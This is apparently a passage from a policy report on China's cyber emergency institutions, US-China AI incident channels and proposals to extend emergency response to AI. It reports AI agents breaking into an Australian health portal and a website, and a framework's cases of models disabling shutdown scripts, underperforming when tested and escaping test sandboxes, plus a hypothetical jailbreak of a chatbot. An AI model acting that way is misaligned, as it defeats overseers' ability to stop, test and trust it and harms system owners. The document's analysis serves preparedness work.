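| Foreign hacking-capable models, September 2026 | Possible misuse against Chinese systems | Owners of the systems at risk |
| Agents that took over a website, September 2026 | Unintended action by the AI itself | The developer and the website's owner |

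Chinese agencies gave their most detailed instructions for the cases that looked most like ordinary software. For agents that act in unintended ways, the advice is essentially to limit what the agent can access and to stop it if it misbehaves. This is sound for an agent on a laptop, but it assumes that the user notices in time and that the agent stops when told to.

### Why none had a colour

No published account of these warnings mentions a blue, yellow, orange or red level. The agencies used adjectives instead. NVDB wrote of "relatively high" risks in some versions of OpenClaw and of "serious" harm from Claude Code. CNCERT's description of OpenClaw's default settings was reported as "extremely fragile" in Jiang's report and "inherently weak" in The Hacker News (2026). A security manager cannot tell whether "extremely fragile" is worse than "serious", or whether either would be a yellow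 warning.

The legal definition does not explain why there was no coloured warning. An agent that lets an intruder into a bank, or deletes a company's records by mistake, harms systems or data and could cause an incident under the 2017 plan. Banks, factories and universities were all using OpenClaw, so under the plan's rule on threats that cross sectors, the national emergency office would have been responsible for issuing a coloured warning. Officials may have judged that an incident was not likely enough to justify one. They may also have wanted to reserve coloured warnings for actual attacks, which is sensible because agencies publish advice on flawed software every week and people would soon ignore a permanent blue warning.

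An uncoloured notice, however, triggers none of the plan's duties. Nobody has to keep staff on call, report back, meet a time limit or announce when the danger is over. A company that installed OpenClaw in October 2026 would have found the March notices online with no indication of which parts still applied.

### How the agencies' warnings fitted together

Chinese agencies divided the work of warning about OpenClaw better than the number of notices suggests. NVDB warned early, CNCERT explained the risks, the police ministry's centre drew attention to exposed machines, and the state security ministry reached people unfamiliar with vulnerability databases. The agencies broadly agreed that users should keep the agent off the open internet, give it few permissions and be careful with add-ons.

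The advice became stricter over time. On 10 March CNCERT recommended tighter network controls, careful management of plugins and prompt updates. Twelve days later its joint guidelines told individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers. Someone who had followed the first notice would have had to reinstall OpenClaw on another machine. They might also have missed the new advice, since they could reasonably have stopped reading after the fourth or fifth notice in between.

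No agency publicly took the lead on OpenClaw. This did little harm, because each user could act alone and the agencies did not need to agree on anything before publishing. They would have needed to agree if the remedy had been to suspend the agent on every Chinese cloud platform at the same time, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would have wanted to know which agency had given the order.

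## CNCERT abroad: partnerships and public accusations

Attackers often work through servers in other countries, so CNCERT and foreign response teams regularly need each other's help. An AI model that escaped its developer could also end up running abroad. But since 2022 Chinese agencies, including CNCERT, have publicly accused the United States of hacking Chinese targets. These accusations may affect how much foreign teams would tell CNCERT in an emergency.

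### How national teams cooperate

A response team has no authority over companies in another country. If criminals rent a server in Guangdong to run a fake website for a Malaysian bank, Malaysia's team sends CNCERT the address and a copy of the page and asks CNCERT to take it down. CNCERT handles the request much like a domestic phishing case. This goes faster if the Malaysian duty officer already knows whom to call, which is one reason response teams spend so much time at each other's conferences.

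Teams also exchange technical indicators, such as the addresses of control servers and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. These are fairly easy to share because another team can search its own networks for them without learning who the victim was.

More sensitive information usually carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Red means only the people addressed may see the information. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green within the security community, and clear with anyone. These colours are unrelated to China's warning levels. The labels have no legal force, so a sender must trust the recipient to respect them, even if the recipient's government asks for the information.

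Finally, teams rehearse together. In a typical drill, every team gets the same fictional attack and has a few hours to analyse the malware and contact the right foreign colleagues.

*Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that a national team's ability to cooperate abroad depends heavily on how its government has set it up. CNCERT's place under the CAC therefore matters to foreign partners as well as to Chinese companies.

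### CNCERT's partners and cases

CNCERT is a full member of FIRST and a founder of APCERT, the Asia-Pacific coalition, according to CNCERT/CC. *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that FIRST had more than 820 teams in over 110 countries by the end of 2025. Cybil Portal's *Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT)* lists 22 economies under APCERT, and the United States is not among them. The list does include India, Japan and Taiwan, so CNCERT has a working forum with teams from places that have serious political disputes with Beijing.

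CNCERT has also held senior positions in APCERT. In 2024 one of its engineers, Xu Yuan, sat on the steering committee and led the information-sharing group, according to the World Internet Conference (2024). Xu also developed the programme for foreign partners.

However, a "partnership" can mean very little. China Daily (2022) reported that by late 2022 CNCERT had signed memoranda with only 33 of its 274 partners. The others may just be names on a contact list, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't commit anyone to respond.

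According to the same article, CNCERT handled more than 10,000 cross-border incidents in the first half of 2022, or about 55 a day. They involved phishing, denial-of-service attacks, malicious scanning, malware and vulnerabilities. Most must have been routine, like most of CNCERT's domestic cases.

In one of the oldest and best-documented cases of cooperation, Microsoft went to an American court in 2012 over 3322.org, a Chinese domain whose subdomains criminals were using to control the Nitol botnet. The domain's owner settled and agreed to redirect malicious subdomains to a machine that CNCERT managed, so infected computers could no longer reach their controllers. Microsoft and CNCERT could both add to the list of subdomains to redirect, at a time when the American and Chinese governments were already arguing about hacking.

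CNCERT's regular exercises are mostly regional. It takes part in APCERT's yearly drill and in one that the Southeast Asian teams run with outside partners. It has also met annually with the Japanese and South Korean teams since 2013. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, has supported CNCERT's annual conference and workshops, according to APNIC's *Security Cooperation*.

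### The accusations against the United States

Several Chinese bodies publish accusations. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a Tianjin organisation with ties to the police ministry, has been the most active. It is easy to confuse with CNCERT because both have "emergency response" in their names. The Ministry of State Security also publishes its own cases. The main ones since 2022 are:

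| Published | Who published it | Alleged target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Virus centre, with Qihoo 360 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | 41 attack tools, some similar to leaked American ones, and the attackers' working hours |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | CNCERT | A materials research institute and a technology company | The attackers' route in, the machines affected and working hours |
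| April 2025 | Virus centre, then Harbin police | The Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in Heilongjiang | Attack counts by country, and three named suspects |
| October 2025 | Ministry of State Security, with a technical report by CNCERT | National Time Service Center | A timeline, 42 attack tools and similarities to leaked code |
| November 2025 | Virus centre | LuBian, a bitcoin mining pool | The movement of stolen coins that the US government later held |

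On 18 December 2024, CNCERT announced that it had dealt with two attacks by what it suspected was an American intelligence agency. It did not name the victims or the agency. Fuller reports followed on 17 January 2025. In one case, the attackers entered a materials institute through a flaw in its document-security system in August 2024, then used the institute's own software-update server to install malware on more than 270 computers. In the other, the attackers had access from May 2023 to the mail server of a company working on smart energy and digital technology, and they went on to control more than 30 other devices.

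These details are useful to anyone running the same software, but the evidence about the culprit is much weaker. CNCERT said the attackers of the materials institute worked mainly between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays, US Eastern time, and took American holidays off. That fits an American agency, but other countries share the time zone, and a careful attacker could deliberately choose those hours. The US government gave no detailed public answer. The day CNCERT published its fuller reports, the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese hacker and a Sichuan company over intrusions into the Treasury's own systems and American telecoms networks.

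**The Asian Winter Games.** Harbin hosted the games in February 2025. On 3 April the virus centre reported about 270,000 foreign attacks on the event's information systems, 63% of them from American addresses. By themselves, these figures are weak evidence of a serious American attack, because the count can include automated scans and anyone can rent an American server. On 15 April Harbin's police put three people on a wanted list as employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. The police did not publish the evidence connecting these people to the attacks, so outsiders could not check the most serious part of the accusation.

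**The National Time Service Center** in Xi'an generates Beijing Time, which telecoms networks, banks and power grids use to synchronise their systems. On 19 October 2025, the state security ministry said that the NSA had broken into staff members' phones from March 2022 and into the centre's computers from April 2023. It said the attackers later used 42 specialised tools and tried to reach the timing system itself.

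CNCERT's technical report described how the tools worked together and hid their traffic under several layers of encryption. It linked the phone attacks to Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian company Kaspersky discovered in 2023 but never attributed to a government. CNCERT also found close similarities between one tool and NSA software leaked by the Shadow Brokers, the group whose leak made WannaCry possible. Similar code is better evidence than office hours, although anyone could have studied the leaked version for eight years. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the allegation, and the American embassy called China the most active cyber threat to US networks.

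Few outside analysts doubt that the NSA spies on China, and they have mostly criticised China's evidence. In February 2024 Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne argued that Chinese reports recycled leaked American documents and rarely included the technical proof that Western companies publish. Cary traced the campaign of accusations to July 2021, when the United States and its allies jointly blamed China for hacking Microsoft Exchange servers. In 2025 Lina Lau, an incident responder, paid more attention to the reports on the university attack and compiled the methods they described, without vouching for the attribution. CNCERT's report on the time centre addresses some of Cary's criticism because it has far more technical content than the earlier notices.

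In 2026 Chinese ministries also began warning about American AI companies. MIIT issued a notice about Claude Code, and the state security ministry issued one about OpenAI's agents. Both notices made accusations about products and did not claim that the US government had hacked Chinese targets.

Western agencies make public accusations too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that CNCERT would normally contact about an incident, has repeatedly accused Chinese state hackers of entering American infrastructure. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries signed a joint advisory that named three Chinese companies as suppliers to such hackers. Western advisories usually include more indicators that defenders can use, but they also withhold much of the intelligence behind the attribution.

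### Would foreign teams trust CNCERT in an AI emergency?

The main reason to think CNCERT would be a usable contact is its long record of ordinary work. Its number of partners kept growing until at least 2023, even though it moved under the CAC in about 2018 and the virus centre's major accusations began in 2022. In 2024, a CNCERT engineer was leading APCERT's information-sharing group. Foreign teams evidently did not break off contact, and staff who handle phishing cases together every week can probably reach each other in a crisis.

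These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from CNCERT, Chinese media and a Chinese-led conference, and they cover only the number of partners and cases, not how much the partners revealed. A foreign team can send CNCERT a hundred phishing addresses a day and still withhold anything it considers secret. The partner figures also end before December 2024, when CNCERT itself began accusing the United States.

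Foreign teams have a more practical reason than the tone of Chinese statements to withhold information from CNCERT. In 2023 Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported that flaws submitted to MIIT's database also reached organisations connected with the state security ministry, which runs hacking operations abroad. A team that told CNCERT about an unpatched flaw could worry that an intelligence service would use it for hacking. Even honest CNCERT engineers may be unable to promise that the information will go no further. Chinese teams have a similar reason to be wary of American ones, since CISA works closely with the NSA.

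Political disputes can also cut off technical contacts directly. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American trade restrictions, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CNCERT has not been suspended, but it would be most likely to lose its membership in a serious international crisis, when that membership might be most useful.

Mistrust has since spread to AI security. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, wrote that the Chinese and American governments increasingly treated AI safety as a strategic matter while trusting each other less. It mentioned American reviews of Chinese models and a dispute over whether Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models.

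How much this matters depends on what a foreign team would need to share. If an escaped model were attacking hospitals from a server in Guizhou, an American team could send CNCERT the address and a few lines of traffic records. The team would lose nothing by sending them, and CNCERT could handle the request through its ordinary procedure. If a certain prompt made a popular model explain how to build a weapon, the warning would be dangerous to share, so the team would probably leave out the prompt, and CNCERT would then have trouble confirming the danger. The theft of a frontier model's parameters would be harder still to report, because a full report would reveal how a rival's best model was protected.

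CNCERT is therefore a plausible contact for the first kind of emergency but a doubtful one for the others. Its accusations probably do some damage, but it matters more who else in Beijing would read the message.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In 2026 the two governments began to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that amounted to national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks.

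China was slower to confirm this. On 24 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, and its spokesman suggested asking the competent department, without naming it, according to 第一财经's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？外交部回应* (2026). Two days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents".

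The White House's version is much the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that this version does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift into global governance.

Accounts differ on whether the channel already works. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) quoted former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who understood by early October that the channel had begun operating. But Wang Zhiyuan's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) cited Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that the hotline was still a concept. On 10 November Bessent said the countries had agreed to establish a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on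 AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement is certain, but it is much less certain that anyone has used or tested the channel.

### What an alert would have to cover

Wang describes the reported threshold as an AI event that could seriously threaten national security, such as a destructive loss of control, leaked technology, an attack on critical facilities, or one involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A high threshold keeps trivial cases off the line, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a case meets it. In Wang's view, China is wary of any arrangement in which the United States alone writes the definition.

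*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, listed much of what the negotiators still had to settle: a shared way to classify risks, which incidents to report, the deadline for reporting them, what a report should include, and the consequences for failing to report. China's domestic cyber system already has a version of nearly all of these. Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that they planned to discuss specifics in November.

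The November summit in Shenzhen apparently did not settle these points in public. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Two events from 2026 suggest how different the alerts could be. In the spring, American military analysts used a chatbot whose report wrongly claimed that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to CNN's account, which Wang retells, special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the report was false. Neither government has said that this incident led to the channel. A call between officials could have prevented a clash, but CNCERT could have added little, since no network had been attacked.

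The other case was a network intrusion. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into a portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. CCTV reported that OpenAI noticed only in August and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. A hotline between governments could not have helped before August, because the American government could not pass on something the company had not found. It could have shortened only the few weeks between the discovery and the email, and only if OpenAI had told Washington first.

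### Who would answer, and CNCERT's possible part

Bessent has led the work on the American side, so the Treasury is the most visible contact there. According to Wang, no Chinese organisation has publicly taken responsibility for the hotline. He Lifeng led the September talks, and the commerce ministry confirmed the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. Neither is an obvious contact for urgent technical reports, such as the address of a server that an AI model has taken over.

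The official announcements do not mention CNCERT. It could still support a political contact by checking the technical details of an American alert and finding the Chinese companies affected. Any order to block an address would then have to come from the telecoms regulators. If the first call went to an economic official who had never dealt with CNCERT, the process could take hours, and the American caller might not know whether anyone was acting on the alert.

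The first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, stalled because the two sides' political and technical representatives did not match, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The paper recommends sending senior officials together with real technical experts.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a more permanent structure, modelled partly on the two militaries' long-running talks about encounters at sea. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity representatives. They would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. CNCERT could join one of the technical groups as CISA's counterpart.

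American politicians disagree about how far to cooperate with China. Semafor reported that Senator James Lankford supported talks about limits on AI, while Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared the theft of intellectual property. A narrow arrangement between CNCERT and CISA might ease some of that concern. The two agencies could begin by exchanging duty phone numbers and testing them every month with a harmless message, before either side had to reveal anything about its models.

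## Official steps and expert proposals to extend the system to AI

In September 2025, TC260 released a guide to AI emergencies for Chinese companies, a year before Beijing and Washington agreed on a channel for AI incidents. TC260 took most of the guide's structure from the rules for cyber incidents. Officials and scholars have also proposed further steps, but few would make CNCERT responsible for them.

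### The 2025 emergency guide

The idea goes back to at least August 2024, when the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua that China would develop standards for AI safety testing and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 published a draft of the guide that December and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. Work had therefore begun before Xi's April 2025 speech, although the speech must have made it harder to drop. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) gives the guide's issue date as 15 September 2025, and TC260 released it a week later.

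TC260 wrote the guide for companies that provide generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. The guide does not clearly apply to a laboratory that has trained a model but not yet released it, because the laboratory provides no service.

The guide is not legally binding. It belongs to TC260's series of "practice guides", which the preface to another guide in the series, the draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), describes as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. Companies still have some reason to follow the guide, because it gives them a template for the security emergency plans that GB/T 45654, a national standard from April 2025, calls for providers to prepare. Zhang and colleagues describe this standard as one that providers must satisfy before they can offer a model to the public.

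**Ten categories.** The categories come from GB/T 20986, the 2023 national standard for classifying cyber incidents. That standard has malicious programs, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failures, operating violations, latent hazards, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". "Abnormal behaviour" sounds as if it could cover a misbehaving AI model, but in the cyber standard it means unusual access or traffic. AI Safety in China groups the guide's incidents under just three headings:

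- Content security, meaning harmful or illegal output.
- Data security, such as leaks, tampering and poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the training data.
- Cyberattacks, such as altering a model or flooding its service with traffic.

The guide's content heading includes a chatbot that teaches people how to hack or steal data. This is an important change from the 2017 plan, because the chatbot can cause an incident even if no network has been damaged. The heading could easily be extended to a chatbot that teaches someone to make a virus. But AI Safety in China found that the guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks, and not at all to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control.

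Companies grade incidents on a four-level scale by the importance of the affected service and data, the company's business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). For example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security falls in the top grade, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data falls in the second. The headline of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) reflects the emphasis on content, although the guide also covers attacks on AI services.

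**Four phases.** The provider has tasks in each:

1. In preparation, it writes response strategies, sets up an incident response team, decides who must hear about which problems, trains staff and holds drills. It also keeps a library of test questions up to date.
2. In monitoring and early warning, it watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as system traffic, in real time. Automated alerts tell staff when something looks wrong.
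3. In the response, it classifies the incident, activates its plan and contains the problem, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. It reports significant incidents to regulators.
4. In the review, it audits what happened, shares the lessons, and updates its strategies, manuals and training.

Suppose someone posts a prompt online one night that makes a popular chatbot give working instructions for breaking into hospital systems. The company's monitoring detects several hundred such answers by 11 p.m. The engineer on duty classifies this as a content incident, blocks the prompt and suspends the feature it exploits. The company tells its regulator, retrains the model over the following weeks and adds the prompt to its library of tests for the next version.

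The guide places monitoring inside the company, beyond the reach of CNCERT's sensors. But a prompt that gets instructions from one company's chatbot may also work on three other companies' chatbots the same night. Under the guide, lessons are not shared until the review, and by then anyone who wanted the instructions could have them.

### What TC260 copied from the 2017 plan

| | 2017 plan | 2025 guide | Copied or new |
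|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, ministries and network operators | Companies that provide generative AI services | New focus |
| Incident types | Seven, with content handled under another plan | Ten, with content included | Adapted from a newer cyber standard |
| Grades | Four | Four | Copied |
| How to grade | Any one of three tests: disruption, data or other threats | Importance of the service and data, business loss and social harm | Adapted |
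| Monitoring | Networks and systems | Model inputs, outputs and parameters, plus traffic | Mostly new |
| Warning | Officials issue one of four colours | Automated alerts go to the company's staff | New |
| Response | Levels IV to I, with a national headquarters at the top | The company follows its own plan | New |
| Containment | Isolate systems, repair them and restore service | Suspend the service or retrain the model | Partly new |
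| Reporting | Up to the national emergency office | To regulators, for significant incidents | Copied in outline |
| Drills | At least once a year | Part of the company's preparation | Copied in outline |
| Review | Within 30 days, in principle | An audit, then updated manuals and training | Copied in outline |
| Force | An official plan that provinces and ministries must carry out | Voluntary guidance | Weaker |

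TC260's guide copies the parts of the cyber system that work inside an organisation but leaves out most of those that connect organisations, such as warnings to other sectors and a headquarters that can give orders to all of them. This is understandable, since the guide is for companies and a technical committee has no power to give ministries new duties. But the government has no official plan to match the guide, so a company that follows it could send its report to an office with no AI procedure.

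The AI guide improves on the 2017 plan by covering content and cyberattacks together. When a chatbot goes wrong, its developer may not know for hours whether someone has tampered with the model, found a clever prompt or discovered a fault. Under the 2017 plan, officials could have to follow different plans depending on the cause, while the AI guide has one procedure for all of them.

### The Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

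The AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of dangers than the emergency guide but is less specific about what to do. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI without rushing to issue new binding laws.

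**Version 1.0** came out on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition for European standards bodies, lists only TC260 as the issuer, while Zhang and colleagues also credit CNCERT. The framework already called for a way to share information about AI threats, along with emergency plans and drills. It treated loss of control as a distant possibility, in which a future AI might even develop self-awareness, as Reuters reported.

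**Version 2.0** followed on 15 September 2025. CNCERT led the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) described the change as a move from a static list of risks to governing an AI system throughout its life. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle of preventing loss of control was meant to address risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". The drafters also warned that models can absorb knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons during training, and that control over this knowledge could be lost.

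TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a present problem. A box on unintended behaviour describes three kinds of reported case. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Still others escaped their test environments and broke into real systems to improve their scores, which matches the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety test results. Its preface adds that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace.

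TC260 also expanded the principle on loss of control, which now calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The wording is nearly the same as in Xi's speeches of April 2025 and July 2026, so the change mostly shows that the committee has adopted the leadership's language.

TC260 wrote that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate goal could decide on its own to attack other systems, and that in severe cases this might cause a large-scale "cybersecurity incident" without warning. Officials would handle such an incident under the 2017 plan, so the existing system would have a role in at least one form of loss of control.

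Version 3.0 grades AI risks by where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Unlike the incident grades, these risk grades measure how dangerous a system might be before anything goes wrong. A high-risk medical AI may run for years without an incident of any grade.

CNCERT was less visible this time. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the drafting bodies as the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre "and others", which may include CNCERT. CNCERT did help draft TC260's January 2026 guide on using AI safely, as did the emergency management ministry's big data centre, a rare sign of interest from that ministry.

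The Framework is not binding either. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer similarly saw version 2.0 as a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. Neither the emergency guide nor GB/T 45654 yet addresses a model that disables its own shutdown script.

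In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued separate guidelines that go a little further on agents. Reuters reported that developers must improve their ability to notice, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and they focus on what the developer can do to its own agent, as the 2025 guide does for chatbots.

### A proposal for tests before release

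Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, which would require developers to look for dangerous abilities before anyone can use them. Each developer would write a frontier safety policy that names dangerous levels of ability in advance and commits the company to specific safeguards if a model reaches one.

For example, a developer's current model might be able to explain a biology textbook but not help a beginner in a laboratory. The developer's policy would set out what to do when a later model can give that help. To test for this, the developer could run an "uplift study", in which one group of beginners plans an experiment with the model's help and another group uses only other tools. If the first group did much better, the policy would require the developer to tighten its filters, protect the model's parameters more strongly or delay the release.

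The CAC requires many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues propose that registration also require the company to have a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above its current model's ability, and the model to pass tests for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, already has a set of such tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agreeing on safeguards beforehand saves a company from inventing them during a crisis. They add that regular tests could warn officials that a model is approaching a dangerous level and would give investigators a record of what it could do and when. The proposal also fits existing rules. Under a February 2024 draft of what became GB/T 45654, providers were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical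 weapons.

They argue for compulsory policies largely because voluntary ones have worked badly. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. A separate survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Foreign companies have also backed away from promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

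Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only for dangers that people have anticipated and can measure. A company might also choose easy thresholds or report its results selectively. A frontier safety policy covers mainly prevention and monitoring, so officials would still need an emergency plan in case both fail.

### Other proposals

In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His most concrete proposal was an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and give early warnings, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and specific laws on developing and using AI. His reasons included that people were adopting AI quickly, with more than 500 million in China having used AI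 products by June, and that laws and regulators could not keep up. He also worried about foreign intelligence agencies and about Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign AI products.

The published account leaves out who would run the platform and what data it would collect. These details matter because a platform that searched for political rumours would need to read public posts, while one that looked for dangerous abilities would need access to models before their release. Chen's list of threats begins with politics, so the platform might well be better at finding rumours than dangerous abilities.

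An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a plan for international cooperation in November 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with about 40 contributors. AI Safety in China summarised two parts of the plan that resemble an emergency system. Countries would share testing tools and platforms so that they could warn each other. They would also agree on emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment when someone identifies a catastrophic risk.

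The experts wanted the UN to have the central role because only a few countries now take part in cross-border safety tests. Wider participation makes sense because an escaped model could rent servers almost anywhere. But it would also slow decisions, and a government might refuse to halt its leading company's model on the basis of a foreign test. AI Safety in China noted that the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the report probably reflects experts' views more than the leadership's.

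**Proposed power to suspend AI.** Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a "safety valve" in the same period that would give the State Council explicit legal authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology under strict conditions. Zhou argued that existing AI rules were fragmented and left it unclear who was in charge, and cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. The safety valve would come after a general AI law, which the State Council first announced plans for in 2023 but China does not yet have.

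In a September 2024 statement from Venice, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and scientists from other countries called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which gives the idea some standing in Beijing.

**An information service by industry.** Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies share information about incidents, official notices and other useful knowledge with security companies and their customers. Tang made the suggestion in a state television report on version 3.0, carried in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). This modest step would help in a case like the hospital prompt, where three other companies need to hear about it the same night.

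CNCERT's staff do not appear to have published a comparable proposal under their own names. Their influence is easier to see in the documents CNCERT helped write.

### Which proposals build on the cyber bodies

Many of these schemes sound alike because they all mention monitoring, warning and response. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk* (2025), opened by stating that the authorities were extending the four-phase scheme to AI. That scheme is part of Chinese emergency law in general and also applies to floods and epidemics, so using it for AI does not mean putting the cyber agencies in charge of AI.

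| Step or proposal | Who would do the main work | What it takes from the cyber system |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 emergency guide | AI service providers | Incident types, grades and reporting |
| Governance Framework | Government, companies and industry | Cyber bodies as drafters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, with the CAC checking at registration | No cyber emergency body, only the general four phases |
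| Chen Yixin | Not specified | No body named |
| World Internet Conference report | Countries working through the UN | No Chinese cyber body as the base |
| Zhou Hui | State Council | Nothing |
| Venice statement | New or existing institutions | Nothing |
| Tang Ning | Cybersecurity industry bodies | Existing contacts between companies |

Only Tang, among the people in the table, clearly proposes using existing cyber organisations, and those are industry bodies without emergency powers. None of the proposals would make CNCERT or the National Cybersecurity Emergency Office the centre of AI emergency response, so the case for doing so has to rest mainly on what the two can already do.

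### The case for reuse

The best argument for extending the cyber system to AI is speed. The system already has hotlines, duty rotas and reporting deadlines, and TC260 took only nine months to turn a draft AI guide into a final one. Chatham House, a British think tank, found that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. If an AI emergency happened next month, Chinese officials would almost certainly call the cyber agencies whether or not anyone had planned it, so it would be better to give those agencies an AI procedure beforehand.

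Reaching for a familiar plan can also cause trouble, because officials may treat the emergency as the kind the plan was written for. A team trained to handle malware would naturally start by looking for an intruder, and could lose a day before considering that the model had acted by itself.

The argument based on **staff** is more mixed. CNCERT's analysts know how to trace a server, preserve evidence and find the right person at a carrier, all of which would help with an escaped model. Their 2025 testing programme also gave them some experience with AI products. But they are unlikely to know whether a paragraph about a biological virus would help someone make it. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in the state television report that China still lacked regular professional tests for several more basic problems, including polluted training data, backdoors in open-source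 components and weak safeguards in models.

**Legal powers** favour the cyber agencies as long as the problem involves a network. Telecoms regulators can order a carrier to block an address, and operators face fines for failing to report an incident. A new AI body would need a law before it could order blocks or impose fines. The amended Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, names no agency and creates no power to stop a model. Zhou would give that power to the State Council.

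**Provincial reach** also helps, mostly with reaching victims. An escaped model could attack a hospital in any province, and CNCERT has a branch in every province. The leading Chinese developers are concentrated in a few cities, such as Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen, so a small expert team could visit them all regularly without provincial branches.

### A separate AI body

A new organisation could hire biologists, chemists and model testers, and be equally responsible for handling weapons plots and escaped AI agents. It also wouldn't inherit the cyber agencies' habit of asking first which system has been damaged. CAICT has pointed out that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly, which supports creating a new organisation.

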